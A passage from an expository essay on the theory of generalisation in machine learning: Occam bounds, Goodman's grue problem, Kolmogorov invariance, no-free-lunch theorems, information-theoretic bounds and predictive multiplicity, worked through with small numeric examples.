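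On the larger question, though, Keinath-Esmail and Louis agree with Herrmann that any restriction to a small enough list gives the guarantee. They say that any other whole-number measure with a lowest value could in principle replace description length. Their example is a learner who somehow knows that the target's code number comes from a formula involving the Ramanujan primes, a special sequence of primes. That learner could succeed by searching a short list of very strange rules. Keinath-Esmail and Louis also note that one of the 1987 paper's four authors later described Occam algorithms as searching a "small" class, without mentioning simplicity.

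Herrmann had also complained that the converse of the original theorem, that everything learnable is learnable by an Occam algorithm, would be more interesting. The 1990 result partly establishes this converse, and Keinath-Esmail strengthened that result by removing the output length's dependence on δ. But Keinath-Esmail and Louis don't think it justifies Occam's razor either. It shows that an Occam algorithm exists for many learnable classes, but another algorithm may learn the same class with fewer examples.

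Favoring low complexity is a reasonable default when nobody knows what kind of classifier to expect. Someone who knows something about the target can commit to a better list. In either case, a long classifier and a short one deserve the same trust if they have the same advance weight and the same record.

### The choice of language

Putting simple classifiers first is a definite instruction only once someone has chosen a language for describing them. The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the best-known illustration in his 1955 book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*. He defined something as "grue" if it is examined before a certain future date and is green, or is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Describing emeralds as green leads people to expect that the next one examined after the date will be green, while describing them as grue leads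 people to expect that it will be blue.

Goodman answered the objection that "grue" is more complicated because its definition mentions a date. He defined a matching word, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need to mention the date to define "green".

The number rules from the first table behave the same way. Rule E gives a plus to even numbers, and rule V gives a plus to even numbers up to 24 and to odd numbers above 24. Both fit the six examples, the largest of which is 23. The table shows how long each rule is in two small languages, one with E as its only built-in test for odd and even numbers and the other with V instead.

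| Rule | Language with E built in | Language with V built in |
|---|---|---|
| E: even | `E(x)`, 4 characters | `V(x)!=(x>24)`, 12 characters |
| V: even up to 24, odd above | `E(x)!=(x>24)`, 12 characters | `V(x)`, 4 characters |

Each rule is 64 bits shorter than its rival in its own language. The two languages lead to opposite conclusions about 26, and a user could have chosen either before seeing any examples. Fixing the code in advance therefore prevents cheating but does not ensure that the code is correct. Goodman suggested that people are right to rely on "green" because they have a longer record of using it in predictions. He called this entrenchment. It is a fact about a word's history, so it belongs to the user's background knowledge rather than the form of the rule.

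Random sampling reduces the problem when new inputs come from the same source as the training data. If six examples are drawn at random from the numbers 1 to 100, the chance that all of them are 24 or below is about one in 5,000. A single example above 24 eliminates either E or V. Such rivals are dangerous mainly when they differ in a region that the training data don't cover.

### The invariance theorem and its constant

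Defenders of Kolmogorov complexity reply that the choice of language matters only to a limited extent. Let A and B be two universal machines. Someone can write a translator, a program that lets A run any program meant for B. Putting the translator in front of B's shortest program for a classifier c gives a working program for A, so

K_A(c) ≤ K_B(c) + t

where t is the length of the translator. The same reasoning gives a limit in the other direction, usually with a different constant. This is the invariance theorem. Because t is the same for every c, a translator of a few hundred bits makes almost no difference to a classifier whose shortest program has a billion bits.

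The choice of machine can decide which of two short classifiers counts as simpler, because it can shift the comparison by as much as the sum of the two constants. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, estimate that the constants in one of their theorems, which are the lengths of short programs for simple transformations, are around 100 to 500 bits on a natural machine. E and V differ by only 64 bits, so constants of that size could easily reverse their order. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that the choice of machine can matter a good deal for small problems, but they expect the effect to disappear for natural machines once there are more than about 1,000 inputs.

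The constant matters less to the Occam bound as the number of examples grows. With n examples, a 300-bit translator adds 208/n to the ceiling on error. That is 21 percentage points with 1,000 examples and 0.2 points with 100,000. With the six examples of the number puzzle, it is more than 3,000 points, which outweighs any difference between the rules. More data make it less important which of two rules is simpler, because both ceilings move towards zero, but they do not settle the question, because the constant stays the same size.

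The word "natural" also matters here. For any length, someone can design a universal machine whose translator is longer. The theorem guarantees only that some constant exists for each pair of machines, which is no reason to regard one machine as the right starting point.

Practical measures of complexity face a further difficulty, which Keinath-Esmail and Louis credit to the philosopher Sven Neth. The invariance theorem applies to shortest programs, which no general procedure can find. Real predictions have to rely on computable approximations, such as file compressors, and the theorem does not limit how much these depend on the language.

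Keinath-Esmail and Louis nevertheless regard dependence on language as an unavoidable part of learning. Their example concerns rules made of three "and" phrases joined by "or", such as the spam rule "a link and a price, or an unknown sender and an attachment, or capital letters and exclamation marks". Finding a rule in this form that fits a set of examples is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. But every such rule can also be written as "or" phrases joined by "and", and there is a fast method for finding a rule in that second form. The rewritten rule is often longer, so the language that makes descriptions shortest isn't necessarily the best one to learn in. The spam rule, for example, grows from three phrases with two conditions each to eight phrases with three conditions each.

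### Counting every possible labelling

If no language is privileged, perhaps no way of generalising is either. The no-free-lunch theorems, which Wolpert and the computer scientist Cullen Schaffer proved in the 1990s, make this worry precise. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain them with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which makes eight kinds. Each kind is either tasty (T) or not (N), so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible labellings.

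Suppose a learner has tasted six kinds and disliked them all. Four of the 256 labellings fit that experience, one for each way of labelling the two remaining kinds. A learner that prefers simple rules will predict "not tasty" for both. Another learner might predict "not tasty" for the first and "tasty" for the second. The table shows how many mistakes each learner makes.

| True labels of the two untasted kinds | Mistakes by a learner predicting N, N | Mistakes by a learner predicting N, T |
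|---|---|---|
| N, N | 0 | 1 |
| N, T | 1 | 0 |
| T, N | 1 | 2 |
| T, T | 2 | 1 |

Each learner makes four mistakes in eight predictions, and so would a learner that made either of the other two possible pairs of predictions. The same is true whatever the first six labels are, so every learner has an average error of 50% on unseen kinds across all 256 labellings. Sterkenburg and Grünwald give a similar count for predicting whether breakfast will be tasty on each of three days. There are 128 possible prediction methods and eight possible histories. Every method gets all three days right in one history, two days right in three histories, one day right in another three, and no days right in the remaining one.

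Preferring simple rules therefore gains nothing on average, and neither does any other preference. Wolpert, in *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error* (1992), concludes that reasoning alone cannot connect success on a training set with success outside it, so anyone who relies on such a connection is assuming something about the physical world. He expresses this assumption with two lists of numbers, one describing the learner and one describing the world. Performance depends on their inner product, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) restates this with one entry in each list for every possible target. A learner does well when it favours the targets that tend to occur in the world.

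The theorems also apply to choosing between learners. In cross-validation, a researcher repeatedly holds out part of the data and keeps the method that makes the fewest errors on the held-out parts. Averaged over all labellings, cross-validation performs the same on unseen inputs as anti-cross-validation, which keeps the method that makes the most errors.

This is consistent with the Occam bound and the held-out test, which hold for any target, because the two kinds of average are different. If all labellings of a large domain are equally likely, a short classifier will almost never fit the data. The chance that any of 2²⁰ classifiers agrees with 100 distinct examples is at most 2²⁰ × 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10²⁴. The bound doesn't guarantee that any classifier will fit well, so it still holds when none does.

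In such a world, even a classifier that passed 1,000 fresh tests would be right only half the time on the remaining inputs. The no-free-lunch theorems are correct about that world, but the probability of a classifier passing all 1,000 tests there is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Someone who sees one pass therefore has overwhelming reason to stop believing that all labellings are equally likely, unless they had ruled out every alternative in advance.

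### Replies to the no-free-lunch theorems

Lattimore and Hutter reject the uniform average because, if all labellings were equally likely, a green sky tomorrow would be as likely as a blue one even after a thousand years of blue skies. They propose Solomonoff's prior instead, under which each extra bit of program length halves a program's contribution to a labelling's weight. They then prove that some learner has an expected error below 50%. The proof uses the fact that the labelling "everything gets a plus" keeps a noticeable share of the weight however large the domain becomes, so the learner should guess plus when all the training labels are plus. Lattimore and Hutter call this result extremely weak.

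Their main theorem, which is more useful, applies to a learner that chooses the simplest labelling of the whole domain that agrees with its examples. When the learner sees only a small part of a large domain with a simple list of inputs, its error on the rest is at most roughly twice the complexity of the target divided by the number of examples. For a target of 500 bits and 100,000 examples, that is about 1%, before adding the constants. This bound is close to the ratio reading of the heuristic, but it uses the complexity of the target, which the user doesn't know.

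The theorem also requires a broad selection of examples. Lattimore and Hutter describe a domain of the sixteen 4-bit strings, where the correct label is the first bit. A learner that sees only the first eight strings, from 0000 to 0111, sees only the label 0. The simplest rule that fits is "always 0", which is wrong on all eight remaining strings. If the strings were chosen by coin tosses, the learner would probably find the right rule.

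Lattimore and Hutter describe the bias towards simplicity as universal because it favours no particular style of structured problem. That claim depends on the invariance theorem, and for a small problem the choice of reference machine can introduce considerable bias. Their learner also cannot be run exactly, since finding the simplest labelling means computing Kolmogorov complexity. They prove that a preference for simplicity helps if targets tend to be simple, but whether targets do tend to be simple is an empirical question.

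Sterkenburg and Grünwald give a reply that does not depend on simple targets. They regard the uniform distribution as an unmotivated assumption that amounts to assuming learning is impossible. Their main point is that the theorems treat a learning algorithm as a function of data alone, while many standard methods also require the user to supply a model. A model here is a set of candidate classifiers that expresses what the user already believes about the problem. It is reasonable to demand that such a method do as well as possible relative to whichever model the user supplies.

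Cross-validation can meet that demand, unlike anti-cross-validation, which is a reason to prefer it even though the two perform equally well on average over all labellings. Sterkenburg and Grünwald do accept from the theorems that no method can succeed everywhere using data alone. This fits Sterkenburg's argument for simple classes and has the same limit, since the user's model may be bad.

Goldblum and colleagues ask empirically whether real problems look like random labellings. Almost every random list of labels is incompressible. For 1,000 coin tosses, the chance that some program shortens the list by more than 100 bits is at most about one in 10³⁰. They use this fact to prove their own no-free-lunch theorem, that no classifier of limited description length can do appreciably better than guessing on a large enough dataset with random labels.

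They then show that real labels are compressible, by using trained neural networks as compressors. When there are two possible labels, a network that gives the correct one a probability of 90% reduces the space needed to record it from one bit to 0.15 bits. At that rate, 50,000 labels would take about 7,600 bits rather than 50,000. This saves space overall only if describing the network takes fewer bits than the difference, so they also count the compressed network and the decompression code. They still achieve large savings on most of the tables of data they try and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small labelled pictures. These savings are large enough to reject, with extremely high confidence, the hypothesis that the labels are random.

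Data on different subjects also seem to share this structure. Goldblum and colleagues turned each row of tables of data, such as airline delays and ad clicks, into a small picture, then trained networks designed for image recognition on the pictures. The networks predicted well even though the pictures had no meaningful spatial pattern, and bounds on their error based on their compressed size came close to the measured error.

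Their other experiments used language models that OpenAI released in 2019 and 2020. They generated number sequences from short arithmetic formulas and measured the probability that GPT-3 gave to each one. The probability fell exponentially with the length of the shortest formula that generates the sequence, and the bias toward simple sequences was stronger in the largest version, with 175 billion parameters, than in much smaller ones. Untrained copies of GPT-2, with random parameters, also tended to produce repetitive sequences. These models are several generations old, so the measurements are historical evidence about such networks and don't describe current systems.

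The results make it hard to use the no-free-lunch theorems against a preference for simplicity in ordinary practice. They give weaker evidence about why the preference works. Keinath-Esmail and Louis think the important open question is why the data people care about are so simple. Part of the answer may be that people seldom build and publish a dataset unless they expect its labels to be predictable. Data from a new problem that wasn't selected this way could be less simple.

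Compressibility is also too coarse a test to choose between close rivals. Suppose a list gives the correct parity of a million numbers, none above 24. E and V would each compress the list to a few dozen bits beyond the inputs themselves, and the 64-bit difference between them would depend on which one the language had built in.

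## What complexity given the dataset and other classifiers measures

The Occam bound depends on K(c), the length of a classifier's whole description. Some of that description may repeat information that the training set already contains. The amount is the difference between the classifier's length from scratch and its length given the data:

shared information = K(c) − K(c | D)

So K(c) is the sum of the information that c shares with D, which the examples could supply, and K(c | D), which must come from somewhere else. Knowing the classifier shortens the description of the dataset by as much as knowing the dataset shortens the description of the classifier, up to a logarithmic error. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) cites this result, called the symmetry of information. It holds because a program that produces both c and D can produce either one first, and its total length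 is about the same in both orders.

### Three classifiers that fit the same data

Suppose the inputs are the 1,024 strings of ten bits, and the correct label is "yes" when the last bit is 1. The training set has 100 of these strings, 50 picked at random from each label. Three classifiers fit it perfectly. The first is the target rule. The second is a lookup table that answers "yes" for the 50 positive examples and "no" for everything else. The third is a random table, which has the right label for the 100 examples and a label chosen by coin toss for each of the other 924 strings.

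There are about 2²⁸⁴ ways to choose 50 strings from 1,024, so a plain list of the positive examples takes about 284 bits. All 50 end in 1, so a program that picks them out of the 512 strings with that ending needs only about 232 bits. Given D, a program for the lookup table needs no list, only the instruction to answer "yes" when D marks an input as positive. The random table agrees with the target on about 562 of the 1,024 strings, so a program that uses the target can describe the table in about 1,017 bits. Given D, a program has to specify only the 924 coin tosses.

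| Classifier | Bits from scratch | Bits given D | Bits shared with D | Errors on the 924 unseen inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target rule | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0 |
| Lookup table | 232 | almost 0 | 232 | 462 |
| Random table | 1,017 | 924 | 93 | about 462 |

The figures leave out each program's fixed instructions, which would add perhaps a few dozen bits in a compact language.

The lookup table and the target rule are equally complex given the data, but the lookup table is wrong on half of the unseen inputs and the target rule on none, so a low K(c | D) is not a sign of reliability. A high K(c | D) is not a sign of error either, because if the correct labels were themselves 1,024 coin tosses, the only perfect classifier would also need 924 bits beyond D. K(c | D) counts the bits that neither the examples nor a short rule could supply, whether those bits come from an expert's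 knowledge or from coin tosses.

The amount of information a classifier shares with D is no better a guide. The lookup table shares the most, but its 232 bits only record which positive strings happened to be in the sample. The target shares almost nothing because it is so short.

### Short learning programs

The lookup table is an extreme case of something that happens whenever a computer program does the learning. If a deterministic program A turns D into c, then anyone who has D can reproduce c by running A. So

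K(c | D) ≤ K(A) + a constant

Suppose a training program, including all the software it relies on, takes 10 million bits, a little over a megabyte. It produces a neural network with a billion parameters of 16 bits each. The network takes 16 billion bits to store, but no more than about 10 million to describe given D. The same limit would apply if the program contained a mistake that reversed every label outside the training set.

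If the program uses r random bits, they add at most r bits to K(c | D), as the 924 coin tosses did. But most software gets its random numbers from a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short seed into a long sequence. If a generator with a 32-bit seed filled in the random table, the table's complexity given D would fall from 924 bits to 32 plus the length of the generator, but the table would still be wrong on about half of the unseen inputs.

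A cryptographic generator's output has a short description, consisting of the generator's program and its seed, but someone without the seed might never discover it. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the output passes every randomness test that runs in a reasonable time. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so it is low for this output even though the output looks random to any practical observer.

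Ignoring running time also gives odd results for ordinary learning. Finzi and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, a game-playing system that learned without human games, using only the rules and a short learning algorithm. Its trained models are large and play better than any human, but by Kolmogorov complexity they contain very little information. Finzi and colleagues think this conclusion clearly misses the point. They propose measuring epiplexity, the information in the model that gives the shortest description of the data when programs must run within a time limit. Epiplexity measures how much structure a learner with limited computation can extract, and they stress that it does not guarantee success on any particular new task.

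A time limit would have a considerable effect for large language models. Fortnow (2026), in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, describes their weights as a kind of lossy compression of the training data. Training often takes months and uses hundreds of trillions of tokens (short pieces of text), while a trained model answers in seconds or minutes. With unlimited time, the training program is a short description of the model given its data. With a limit of a few minutes, nobody could rerun the training, so the shortest usable description might be nearly as long as the weights.

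### Separating structure from memorised examples

K(c | D) cannot distinguish a rule from a list, so something else is needed to do so. *The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks, their Structure and their Distance* (Achille, Paolini and colleagues, 2019) addresses a similar difficulty in defining the complexity of a dataset. If a model has access to all the training inputs when it labels one of them, the model's length reveals little about the task. The paper therefore requires the model to label each input without access to the others. It defines the dataset's complexity as the smallest possible sum of the length of the model's description and the number of bits needed to record the correct labels given the model.

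Suppose there are 1,000 examples with two equally common labels. Recording the labels without a model takes 1,000 bits. A 20-bit rule that gets 900 of them right reduces this to about 469 bits, so 20 bits of model save 531 bits of labels. The only way to improve on the rule may be to list its 100 exceptions. The list takes about 464 bits, plus a few to state how many exceptions there are, and saves the remaining 469, so adding it to the model leaves the total length almost unchanged.

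Achille and colleagues treat this one-for-one exchange as the sign that a model has no more shared structure to learn and is memorising individual examples. With coin-toss labels, the exchange is one for one from the start. In the ten-bit example, the target rule needs a few dozen bits of description to save about 100 bits of labels, whereas the lookup table needs 232 bits to save the same 100. The comparison uses the whole of K(c), so it detects the lookup table, whereas K(c | D) did not.

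In practice nobody can find the shortest model for each level of fit, so Achille and colleagues also define a version of the measure for neural networks. It allows some noise in each weight and counts only the precision that matters for fitting the labels. A weight that can change freely without affecting the fit adds nothing to the complexity.

### Information taken from the data

The random table has by far the longest description of the three classifiers, but its coin tosses don't depend on the examples. *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms* (Xu and Raginsky, 2017) gives a bound on the expected gap between training error and true error that replaces description length with the mutual information between the training set and the learner's output, written I(D; c). The coin tosses don't increase this bound.

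Mutual information is an average over the training sets that a source might produce. It equals H(c) − H(c | D), where the entropy H is the average number of bits needed to record an outcome, and H(c | D) is the average number still needed once D is known. It is thus an averaged counterpart of the shared information in the table above. For error rates, with I(D; c) in bits, the bound is

average generalisation gap ≤ √(I(D; c) ln 2 / (2n))

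This bound resembles the noisy Occam bound, but I(D; c) replaces K(c), and there is no δ because it limits an average rather than the result of a single training run.

The proof compares a classifier's error on its own training set with its error on another set of n examples from the same source. The error on the other set equals the true error on average, because the classifier wasn't trained on that set. Mutual information measures how much the probability distribution of classifiers paired with their own training sets differs from that of classifiers paired with other sets. If the classifier contains little information about its training set, the two distributions are nearly the same, so the average errors must be close too.

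The proof also covers the ten-bit example, where the training set contains exactly 50 strings of each kind and no repeats. The table compares the bound with the average gap over all 1,024 inputs. It also includes a coin-toss table that does not depend on the training set.

| Learner's output | Information about D | Ceiling on the average gap | Actual average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target rule, whatever the data | 0 bits | 0 points | 0 points |
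| Lookup table | 232 bits | 90 points | 45 points |
| Random table | 93 bits | 57 points | 45 points |
| Coin-toss table that ignores D | 0 bits | 0 points | 0 points |

The random table has a lower ceiling than the lookup table because its coin tosses partly hide which inputs were in the training set. The coin-toss table takes 1,024 bits to describe, and none of them widen the gap. It is useless because it is wrong about half the time on both training and new inputs, but its training error does not make it look better than it is. A small gap indicates a good classifier only when the training error is also small.

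The same reasoning helps with more realistic classifiers. Suppose a classifier takes 500 bits to describe. A designer chose 480 of them before any examples arrived, and the learner used 1,000 examples to choose the other 20. The noisy Occam bound for a 500-bit description allowed a gap of 42 points. Xu and Raginsky's bound allows an average gap of only 8.3 points, because the learned classifier contains at most 20 bits of information about the data.

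Mutual information is also the smallest average value that the divergence term in a PAC-Bayes bound can take. Achille and colleagues show that the prior that achieves this is the distribution of the learner's outputs, averaged over possible training sets. But a user can't calculate this prior without knowing the distribution the data came from, so bounds based on description length remain useful.

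A learning algorithm can be designed to take less information from its data. Xu and Raginsky analyse two ways to do this. One adds random noise to each candidate's training error before picking the lowest. The other, the Gibbs algorithm, picks a classifier at random, with a probability that falls exponentially as its training error rises. A parameter β controls how steeply the probability falls, and the average gap is at most β/(2n). With 1,000 examples and β = 100, the gap is at most 5 percentage points on average. A higher β allows a closer fit but raises this bound.

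### Recognising the training examples

Mutual information can greatly overstate complexity when inputs are real numbers. For example, a learner might classify numbers by a threshold set exactly at the smallest positive example. The class of threshold rules has a VC dimension of 1, so the gap will be small with enough data. But the threshold reveals every digit of one training example, and a real number can have infinitely many digits. The mutual information is then infinite, so the bound places no limit on the gap.

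*Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (Steinke and Zakynthinou, 2020) starts with n pairs of examples, all drawn from the same source. A coin toss for each pair decides which member goes into the training set. Conditional mutual information is the number of bits that the classifier reveals about the coin tosses to someone who sees all the pairs. It is zero if the learner ignores its data, n bits if the classifier reveals the whole training set, and k bits if it reveals k training examples and nothing else.

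The change makes a large difference for long inputs. If the inputs in the lookup-table example were 100 bits long instead of ten, the list of 50 positive examples would take about 4,700 bits instead of 232, although the table would behave much as before. The coin toss can be worked out from the table whenever at least one member of the pair is positive, which is true of three-quarters of random pairs. So with 100 examples the conditional mutual information is about 75 bits, and even longer inputs hardly change it.

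The average gap is at most √(2 × CMI / n), where CMI is the conditional mutual information in natural units (bits multiplied by 0.69). When there are no training errors, the average error is at most 3 × CMI / n. For the threshold learner with 1,000 examples, CMI is at most ln(2,000), or 7.6, because its output depends on a single example. The average gap is therefore at most 12.3 points and the average error at most 2.3%, whereas the earlier bound was infinite.

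Not every learner with a simple class gets such a result. Steinke and Zakynthinou point out that when several classifiers fit equally well, a badly designed learner could encode facts about the training set in its choice among them. For example, a threshold learner could store a copy of its data in the far decimal places of the threshold with almost no effect on its labels. *On information captured by neural networks* (2023) notes that a network's weights may also hold information about the training data that the network never uses for predictions, and therefore measures the information in the predictions instead.

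Later bounds follow this approach. Lu, Frey and colleagues (2026), in *On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors*, review a sequence of bounds that first use the predictions on the paired examples and then only the losses. They describe the tightest bound as an exact characterisation of the gap, but it applies only to the loss function used to calculate it, while a bound based on the classifier itself works for any bounded loss.

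These bounds have two weaknesses for someone deciding whether to trust a classifier. First, they can fail to improve with more data. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) constructs a learning problem in which several of them stay the same size regardless of the number of examples. Second, they describe an average over training runs. Suppose a learner produces a good fixed rule 99% of the time and a lookup table the other 1%. Its conditional mutual information is about 0.01 bits per example, and with 1,000 examples the upper bound on the average gap is about 12 points. That bound doesn't show a user which of the two they received. The Occam bound applies to each classifier individually, so it can flag the lookup table by its length.

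### How complex a fitting classifier must be

A long description may be the fault of the data and not of the learner. The excess reading of the heuristic allows for this by subtracting the complexity of the simplest classifier that fits. Epstein (2022), in *On the Kolmogorov Complexity of Binary Classifiers*, works out how large that complexity is on average, when a distribution p generates the inputs and labels:

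H(labels | inputs) ≤ average complexity of the simplest fitting classifier ≤ H(labels | inputs) + K(p)

The upper limit also has a small logarithmic term. H(labels | inputs) is the average number of bits needed to record the labels once the inputs are known, and K(p) is the length of the shortest program that computes the distribution.

Once the inputs are fixed, any classifier that fits the labels also describes them, because running it on the inputs recovers every label. The lower limit follows because no code can describe labels in fewer bits, on average, than their entropy. For the upper limit, Epstein shows that some classifier that fits the labels can be described in little more than the number of bits needed to describe the distribution and then identify the labels that occurred.

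If the labels contain no noise, the entropy is zero, and the simplest fitting classifier is on average no more complex than the distribution. If each label is decided by a fair coin toss, fitting 1,000 examples requires 1,000 bits. For an intermediate case, suppose the target is a 20-bit rule, but the labeller reverses each label with a probability of 10%. The entropy is then 0.469 bits per example. Because a classifier that fits the labels perfectly also has to reproduce the labeller's mistakes, it needs at least 469 bits on average for 1,000 labels and at least 4,690 for 10,000.

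More data cannot solve this problem. The complexity per example averages at least 0.469 bits however many examples there are, so the simple Occam ceiling on the true error rate of a perfectly fitting classifier of that length is never below 32%. The 20-bit target gets about 10% of the training labels wrong, but with 10,000 examples its true error rate is at most 2.9 points above its training error, so the comparison favours it over the perfectly fitting classifier.

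Epstein also proves that the upper limit cannot be improved in general. For any numbers b and c, there is a learning problem with b bits of label entropy and a c-bit distribution in which the simplest fitting classifier takes about b + c bits on average. So a classifier of a few hundred bits may be as simple as its examples permit. Its excess would then be near zero, but that would not improve its guarantee.

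### Building on earlier classifiers

An earlier classifier b can shorten the description of a new classifier c from K(c) to K(c | b), just as the rule E shortened the description of the rule with exceptions.

This relation isn't symmetric. For example, suppose one table assigns random labels to all 1,024 ten-bit strings, and a second copies those labels for strings starting with 0 and labels the rest "no". Given the first table, one short instruction is enough to describe the second, but describing the first given the second still takes 512 bits.

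Achille and colleagues use the same idea to define a distance between learning tasks. Each task is a dataset, and each dataset has one or more simplest models that capture its structure without memorising examples. The distance from task 1 to task 2 is K(p₂ | p₁), where p₁ and p₂ are such models for tasks 1 and 2. If a task has several such models, the definition uses the least helpful p₁ and the p₂ closest to it. The distance from a complicated task to a simple part of it is small, but it may be large in the other direction.

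The distance is meant to explain when pretraining a network on one task helps with fine-tuning, which means adjusting the network for another task. Achille and colleagues report that a version of the distance computable for neural networks correlates with how easy fine-tuning is. But the distance gives only a lower limit on how hard fine-tuning is. Training usually proceeds in small steps that each improve the fit, and two tasks can be close by this measure even if no such series of steps leads from one to the other.

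Pretraining can also strengthen the guarantee on a classifier's error. The Occam bound allows any shares of δ fixed before seeing the examples, so a user who already has a pretrained network b can give each classifier a share of 2^(−K(c | b)) × δ. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* similarly measures a network's length given a prior that already includes its architecture. Suppose b is 16 billion bits long, and fine-tuning on 100,000 new examples changes it in a way that takes 10,000 bits to describe. If the resulting classifier fits all the new examples, its error ceiling is 6.9%. Without b, its description would be far too long for the bound to guarantee anything.

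This works only if b does not depend on the new examples. If b is the lookup table for those same examples, K(b | b) is almost zero, and the formula would give b a very low ceiling even though b is wrong on half of the unseen inputs. Xu and Raginsky's analysis of learners that run one after another on the same data shows that the correct total adds up the information each stage takes from the data beyond what earlier stages took. If b took 30 bits from 1,000 examples and the fine-tuned version took 5 more, the ceiling on the average gap is 11 points. Counting only the last 5 bits would give 4.2 points.

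The origin of a shared component therefore matters more than its size. Even a few bits weaken the guarantee if they were learned from the same examples, but a component with a billion parameters need not weaken it if they were learned from other data. When a model was trained on a large part of the internet, it may be hard to tell whether its training data included the new examples.

### When two learners form the same category

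Two learners sometimes seem to arrive at the same category even though neither has access to the other's classifiers. A theorem about shortest descriptions gives conditions under which each learner's summary of the category has a short description given the other's.

Suppose ten objects each have a description of 1,000 bits. The first 100 bits are a random pattern shared by all ten, and the other 900 are random and different for each object. The shortest description of one object takes about 1,000 bits, but describing all ten together takes only about 9,100, because the joint description includes the shared pattern once.

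The theorem has two conditions. First, a learner's summary, together with a separate remainder for each object, must be a nearly shortest description of the whole collection. The summary must then contain any information that two objects share, since otherwise their remainders would both repeat it. Second, for each object, the summary and that object's remainder must be a nearly shortest description of that object alone. The summary therefore cannot contain information that even one object lacks.

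Suppose one learner's summary meets the condition on the collection and another's meets the condition on each object. Then the second summary has a short description given the first, because everything in the second is common to all the objects, and the first contains everything common to them. The theorem allows an error that depends on how far the descriptions are from the shortest possible, plus a term that grows with the logarithm of the objects' complexity. When both summaries meet both conditions, each has a short description given the other. For example, if one learner stores the 100-bit pattern forwards and the other stores it backwards, a short program converts either version into the other.

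A learner that memorises all ten objects meets only the condition on the collection. Its 9,100 bits of memory contain the common pattern, so the pattern has a short description given that memory. But reconstructing the memory from the pattern alone takes another 9,000 bits. Short descriptions in both directions are therefore a sign that neither learner has merely memorised its examples.

Many collections have no summary that meets both conditions. For example, if five objects share one pattern and the other five share another, a good description of the whole collection must include both patterns, but neither pattern occurs in every object. The theorem also assumes that the learners use the same universal machine and background knowledge.

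Even when the conditions hold, the summary may not match the intended category. If ten photographs of herons all carry the same watermark, the watermark belongs to the common pattern, and both learners will include it. Although the theorem explains how the learners can agree on what the photographs have in common, it does not establish that their agreement is evidence for the label "heron".

### Copies of a faulty classifier

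Learners that build on a common classifier can repeat its errors. Suppose the library contains the random table from the ten-bit example. Given the table, a classifier that changes one of its labels takes about 10 bits to describe, enough to specify which of the 1,024 inputs is changed, and an exact copy takes almost none. The target rule still takes a few dozen bits, so it is the most complex of the three, although the other two are wrong on about half of the unseen inputs.

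Testing on fresh examples would quickly correct this ranking. On 100 inputs outside the training set, the random table and its copies would make about 50 errors each. But if the inputs were numbers up to a million, 100 of them would probably miss a fault as narrow as the exceptions at 26 and 31, and a copy of the rule with those exceptions would still look simpler than "even".

A short description given b also does not guarantee that c behaves like b. On a problem with two labels, a classifier that always gives the opposite of b's answer takes one instruction to describe given b, yet it disagrees with b on every input. If b is right 95% of the time, this classifier is right only 5% of the time.

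It is safer to measure directly how often b and c disagree. Their error rates can differ by at most the share of inputs on which they give different labels. Suppose a fresh test shows that b has an error rate of about 5%, and a large sample of unlabelled inputs shows that c disagrees with b on about 1% of them. The error rate of c is then roughly between 4% and 6%, whatever its description length. This estimate is reliable only if b was tested on examples from the same source as the inputs c will face.

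## Arbitrary choices among classifiers that fit equally well

Neither the six number examples nor anything people know about numbers supports exceptions at 26 and 31. Whoever wrote that rule could have picked two other exceptions. A classifier's behaviour is arbitrary where neither the training data nor a defensible prior settles it. A prior is defensible if its holder can give a reason for it that concerns the problem, such as experience with number puzzles.

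### Free bits and disagreement

If an arbitrary choice takes r bits to specify, the learner could have produced up to 2^r classifiers that we have equal reason to trust. For example, there are 4,371 ways to choose two exceptions among the 94 unlabelled numbers up to 100, so that choice takes about 12 bits. K(c | D) includes these arbitrary bits, but it also includes bits that come from an expert's knowledge, and it does not show which inputs the arbitrary bits affect.

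Only 93 of the 4,371 rules make an exception of 26. The other 98% label it a plus, so twelve free bits leave its label almost settled. A single free bit can matter much more. "Even" and the rule V, "even up to 24, odd above", both fit the six examples, and someone with no reason to prefer either needs one bit to pick between them. The two rules give opposite labels to all 76 numbers from 25 to 100.

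Extra free bits don't always add doubt, either. Whether the random table of ten-bit strings came from 924 coin tosses or from a 32-bit seed, about half of the alternatives label any given unseen string "yes".

How often the equally good classifiers disagree on the input in question is therefore a better measure than the number of free bits. If a share q of them label the input a plus, two picked independently at random disagree on it with probability 2q(1 − q). For the input 26, this probability is 4% among the rules with two exceptions and 50% between "even" and V.

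Even without labels, the rate at which two classifiers disagree also gives a lower limit on their average error rate. Wherever they give different answers, at least one is wrong, so if they disagree on 16% of inputs, their average error rate is at least 8%. Their agreement doesn't give an upper limit, because two identical classifiers can both be wrong on every input.

### Predictive multiplicity in simple classifiers

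In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman observed that many models can fit the same data equally well but imply different explanations of it. He called this the "Rashomon effect", after a film in which witnesses contradict one another. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) applied the idea to predictions about individual people.

Ambiguity and discrepancy compare a baseline, the most accurate classifier in a class on the training data, with every other classifier in the class whose training error is at most ε higher. Ambiguity is the share of training examples that at least one of these other classifiers labels differently from the baseline. Discrepancy is the largest share that any single one of them labels differently from the baseline.

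One small example has 25 points at each corner of a square. Two opposite corners are positive and the other two negative, so no straight line separates the labels. A linear classifier can get at most three corners right, and it can do so in four ways, each with a different corner wrong. Any two of the four disagree on 50 of the 100 points, so the discrepancy is 50%. Every point's predicted label changes under some choice, so the ambiguity is 100%.

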